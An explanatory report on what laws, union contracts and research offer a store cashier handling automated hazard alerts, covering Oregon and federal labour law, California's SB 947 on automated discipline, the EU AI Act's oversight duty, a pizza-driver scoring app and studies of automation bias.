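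A 2024 Oregon law also requires large warehouses to describe any work quota to workers in writing and bars them from punishing anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. The law doesn't cover stores. If Walmart expected workers to answer 95% of alerts within five minutes, a cashier could not use the law to demand that target in writing, though a warehouse worker probably could. Another Oregon law requires large retailers to give workers their schedules two weeks ahead, but it doesn't regulate what they do during a shift.

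### Finding out what the system records

Searches found no Oregon law in force in December 2026 that requires private employers to tell store workers what their software records about them, or to have a person review automated decisions. The National Law Review's summary of the state's 2026 employment laws includes new rules on wage claims and labour standards for minors. The law firm WSHB lists new technology laws on ticket resale and electronic locks. Oregon's consumer privacy act lets people ask companies for their personal data, but it excludes people acting as employees.

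The state's personnel records law is more useful because it lets employees inspect the records an employer has used to decide on their pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The employer has 45 days to produce them. If a manager used the alert log to discipline the cashier for slow responses, she could ask to see it. If nobody had used the log against her, Walmart could probably refuse.

Seeing the log might not help her much if it didn't include the reason for a slow response. A note she wrote at the time, or an account from a colleague who saw what happened, would be better evidence. Even if she proved that the manager had misread the log, Oregon law generally wouldn't require Walmart to withdraw the discipline.

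### Complaining together

The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, also protects workers without a union. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". If the cashier and two colleagues asked their manager to hold alerts during customer conversations, Walmart could not lawfully punish them for asking. One worker can also be protected if she speaks for others or tries to get them to join her. A purely personal complaint usually isn't protected, and IBTimes UK's account doesn't show whether she had discussed the alerts with anyone at work.

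Her reason for complaining could matter too. In a 2004 nursing home case, *Waters of Orchard Park*, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two employees who had reported excessive heat, because they were acting out of concern for the residents rather than their own working conditions. A complaint that alerts leave a customer waiting has the same weakness, unlike a complaint that 15 alerts a shift make the job unmanageable.

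The Act also generally protects workers who walk out together over working conditions, but generally not those who stay on the clock and refuse only part of their work. So if all the cashiers agreed to keep working but ignore their alerts, Walmart might be able to discipline them lawfully, even though a short walkout would disrupt the store more.

A worker has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order an employer to reinstate her with back pay but can't impose fines. In 2022 the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, proposed presuming that intrusive electronic monitoring violates workers' rights. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

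### California's law on automated discipline

California nearly adopted a broad set of rights for workers managed by software, but settled for a narrower one. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. The most relevant, Senate Bill 947, deals with discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

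Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result it can't corroborate. The worker must get a written notice with the contact details of a human who can explain the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In court, if it's clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

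This might protect a Californian cashier with the same alerts, depending on how her manager used them. The law defines an automated decision system as software that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement, and that materially affects people. It excludes databases and other compilations of data. A record showing only that an alert arrived at 2:00 and closed at 2:09 might therefore fall outside the law, but a weekly "responsiveness score" calculated from those records would fit the definition much better.

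The law would not let her postpone an alert in either case. It governs how an employer treats a worker afterwards, so she would still have to choose between the customer and the phone, though she would be somewhat better protected if she chose the customer.

An analysis of the bill from June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), describes a broader version. Legislators narrowed it before the final vote:

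| | June 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the data behind the software's output |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of data used | A description of the data used |
| Details of the product | Names of the system and its maker | Not required |

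The change to the human check matters most for a worker with an alert log. If the software gives a cashier a low score because she took nine minutes to answer an alert, a reviewer could see the nine minutes in the log and treat the score as corroborated without asking why she was slow. The law allows the reviewer to interview witnesses or look at a supervisor's evaluation, but doesn't require either.

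Enforcement also became weaker. Earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), but the signed law leaves enforcement to California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial for Walmart, though a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", and SB 947 dropped the requirement to notify workers before using a system. With that notice, a cashier might have learned what a new alert system did before she received the first alert on her phone.

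California's new health care laws ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). This is the closest thing to a right to overrule software, and cashiers got no equivalent. Newsom signed seven of the unions' nine AI bills, as Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He vetoed the other two, both on health care.

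### Bills that would keep checkout staff at the checkout

Some proposals on self-checkout would limit interruptions more directly. GovBuddy's *SB 442* (2025) reports that the California bill would have barred stores from giving an employee any other duties while she was monitoring or helping customers at self-checkout. A store that sent her across the building to look at a puddle would probably have broken that rule. The bill covered large stores that devote more than a tenth of their floor to untaxed goods, which in California include most food, so many Walmart Supercenters would have qualified. It would not have given the same protection to a cashier at an ordinary register.

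The bill is almost certainly dead, because the two-year session has ended and bills that don't pass by then lapse. A committee postponed the bill's hearing in August 2025, and no later action has turned up. The law firm Littler still listed it as pending in 2026, while the local news site Secret Los Angeles reported that legislators had shelved it.

An earlier attempt, SB 1446, would have made grocery and drug stores give workers 60 days' notice of certain new technology, but it failed in 2024. The first draft covered anything that might "significantly impact" a worker's core duties, which could easily have included hazard alerts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1446* (2024) warned that this wording could require notice even of a new refrigeration system. It proposed limiting the rule to technology that eliminates, automates or electronically monitors core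 duties. Under that wording, a store could argue that the rule didn't cover its cameras because they monitored the floor rather than the staff.

Rhode Island has passed a law that will require grocery stores to have one staffed lane for every three self-checkout lanes starting in 2027, according to Moran's *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout* (2026). *Governor Signs Restrictions On Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, 2026) adds that the law limits the tasks stores can give to workers who monitor self-checkout. Long Beach, California, requires one employee for every three self-checkout machines. Neither rule is about alerts, but more staff at the front of the store would make it easier to find someone else to check a floor.

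### The EU's human-oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

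These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for workplace systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so they probably don't bind employers yet.

A spill alert might not fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk uses it lists at work include software that decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A camera that detects a puddle and notifies the nearest employee does none of these. If the system chose a cashier because she had answered quickly in the past, or if managers used her response times to evaluate her, the store would have much more reason to treat it as high-risk.

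The Act doesn't apply to an Oregon store. Even in Europe, it would not necessarily let the cashier postpone an alert, because her employer could assign oversight to a manager.

### What unions ask for and have won

A union contract can cover what these laws leave out, but no US Walmart store is known to have one. Workers at a store could vote to unionize, and Walmart would then have to negotiate in good faith, but federal law would not require it to agree to any particular term.

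Unions mostly want to be involved before a system arrives. Stuart Appelbaum is president of the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union, which represents about 100,000 US workers. In *AI Insight Forum*, his written statement to a US Senate forum, he asked for workers to know about every use of AI at their workplace, have access to the data employers collect on them, and have some power over which systems their employers adopt. Some of the union's contracts already require notice of new technology.

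Appelbaum also mentioned Marty, a grocery store robot that looks for spills, and wrote that there was evidence such robots monitor workers too, but the statement gives no details of it. A union might want to know about a spill detector in advance because a camera pointed at the floor can also record who walks past.

The hotel and casino union UNITE HERE has won more detailed terms. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes contracts the union negotiated in 2018, when agreements for nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire. Management must give up to six months' notice of new "labor-replacing" or "labor-transforming" technology, explain what it does, and negotiate before introducing it. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights, up from a quarter at the end of 2019. Harrison writes for a pro-labour outlet and relies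 on the union's own report, so the account may leave out cases where these terms achieved little.

The hazard alerts in the Oregon cashier's case are "labor-transforming," meaning that they change her job without replacing her. Housekeepers in Las Vegas had a similar problem with an app that assigned them one room at a time and put VIP rooms first, so they had to push heavy carts back along corridors they had already covered. They collected their own data on this and won back the right to plan their routes.

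Cashiers could do the same with alerts. If 20 of them each recorded for a week how many alerts they got, how many were false and how many interrupted a customer, they would know more about the system's effects than anyone has published. At five shifts each and ten alerts a shift, they would have records of 1,000 alerts to show their manager. Keeping this record together would also strengthen their claim to protection under federal law.

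Other union terms limit discipline. In one case that Harrison describes, delivery drivers at a large technology company turned a monitoring system into a safety programme that used coaching and joint route reviews instead of punishment. US union contracts also commonly require "just cause" for discipline and let a neutral arbitrator decide disputes. An arbitrator could ask whether the rule about alerts was reasonable, whether the cashier knew about it, and whether the store had punished others for the same thing. Under Oregon's ordinary employment rules, Walmart doesn't have to answer these questions.

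### When the software scores the worker

Some systems score workers directly. For *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, Waite (2026) interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. The store asked drivers to install an app that uses technology from Drivosity. The app scores every trip from 0 to 100 on factors such as speed, braking and cornering, and a leaderboard in the store shows the results.

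Kearney said the store expects scores above 85. Managers write up drivers who fall short and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system. Drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a crash or for accelerating to join a highway. Neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to Waite, so the account of how this store uses the scores, like the account of the Oregon alerts, comes from one worker.

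When a false hazard alert sends a worker to a dry floor, she can see that the software was wrong. A driver can't check a low score so easily, because the app may have measured the braking correctly but not recorded the child who ran into the road. To contest the score, the driver needs a record of the traffic or a manager who will listen.

Kearney's role as a "driver captain" shows how little human oversight may achieve. Kearney has to write up other drivers despite believing that the app misses much of what happens on the road, and by this account has no real power to set the score aside. California's new law would at least require someone to corroborate a score before an employer disciplined a driver primarily because of it, though that person could still do it badly.

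A store could use hazard alerts to rank cashiers on how fast they respond. The ranking would favor a cashier who left customers to answer alerts within a minute over one who stayed with a crying customer. There is no evidence that Walmart does this. But a store could calculate the ranking from the times in its alert log, without new cameras, so a rule that covers hazard detection when a store installs it should also cover later uses of the data.

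### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Human oversight helps only if the person can tell when the system is wrong. Experiments have found that people often can't, or don't look. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

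Experts make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggested one was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

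People oversee software better when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the software's risk scores for these cases wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could draw on what the caller had told them and on the family's records, and they were allowed to disagree with the software.

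A cashier standing over a dry floor can judge an alert even better than those call workers, because she can see that there is no spill. At the register, she may have only the words "possible spill, aisle 12". If the alert included a photograph, she could often recognize a fallen price tag in a few seconds without leaving her customer, though she might mistake glare for a spill, as the software did.

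A manager who reviews the log the next day has the hardest task, since the floor has changed and the customer has gone. To judge the alert independently, the manager would need the camera footage, the cashier's explanation and enough time to consider both. A manager with 20 cases to review in an hour has three minutes for each, which is hardly enough to find the right footage. The manager would also need to be free to clear the worker without justifying each decision to head office.

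Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also warned that oversight can make a poor system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the person checking it. If Walmart let the cashier dismiss alerts and she dismissed a real one from the register, the company could blame her for the fall. Green proposes making institutions justify using a system, and show that the planned oversight works, before they introduce it. A store could do this by running its alerts silently at first and sharing the results with its staff.

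### Employers' objections

Businesses say rules like SB 947 will cost too much. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the June version regulated even low-risk software and that any misstep could bring expensive litigation, including for the smallest employers. It also warned that the bill would discourage tools that might reduce bias in decisions about workers. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, answered that the bill allows automated systems and only requires human involvement in serious decisions. His office quoted him as saying that businesses should not "rely entirely on robo bosses to fire or discipline workers".

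The cost of human review depends on what a person has to review. In an invented example, a store has ten cashiers on duty each day, each gets 15 alerts, and a manager spends one minute reviewing each alert. That takes 75 hours in a 30-day month. If the manager instead reviews only disciplinary cases, ten a month at an hour each, it takes ten hours. SB 947 requires review only of disciplinary cases, so the cost objection is much weaker against it than against a rule that someone must approve every alert.

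Grocers made a similar argument about SB 442. *California Grocery Prices Could Rise if This Self-Checkout Bill Passes, Grocers Argue* (Miller) gives their main objection in its headline. A worker who is allowed only to watch self-checkout does cost the store money, because she can't do other jobs in quiet moments. The bill's supporters replied that self-checkout already costs stores money through theft and leaves one worker to watch as many as ten machines.

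A more serious objection to letting cashiers postpone alerts is that a spill left on the floor can injure someone and expose the store to a lawsuit. A defer button that worked only for minor hazards, with alerts about serious ones going straight to a colleague, would address most of this objection.

Employers can also point out that a cashier who is used to false alerts may dismiss a real one. In the experiments on automation, people mostly erred by trusting the machine too much, so those experiments support this worry less than they might seem to. The hospital studies of alarm fatigue support it more. They also suggest that the most useful thing an employer can do is send fewer false alerts, which doesn't require a new law or a union contract.
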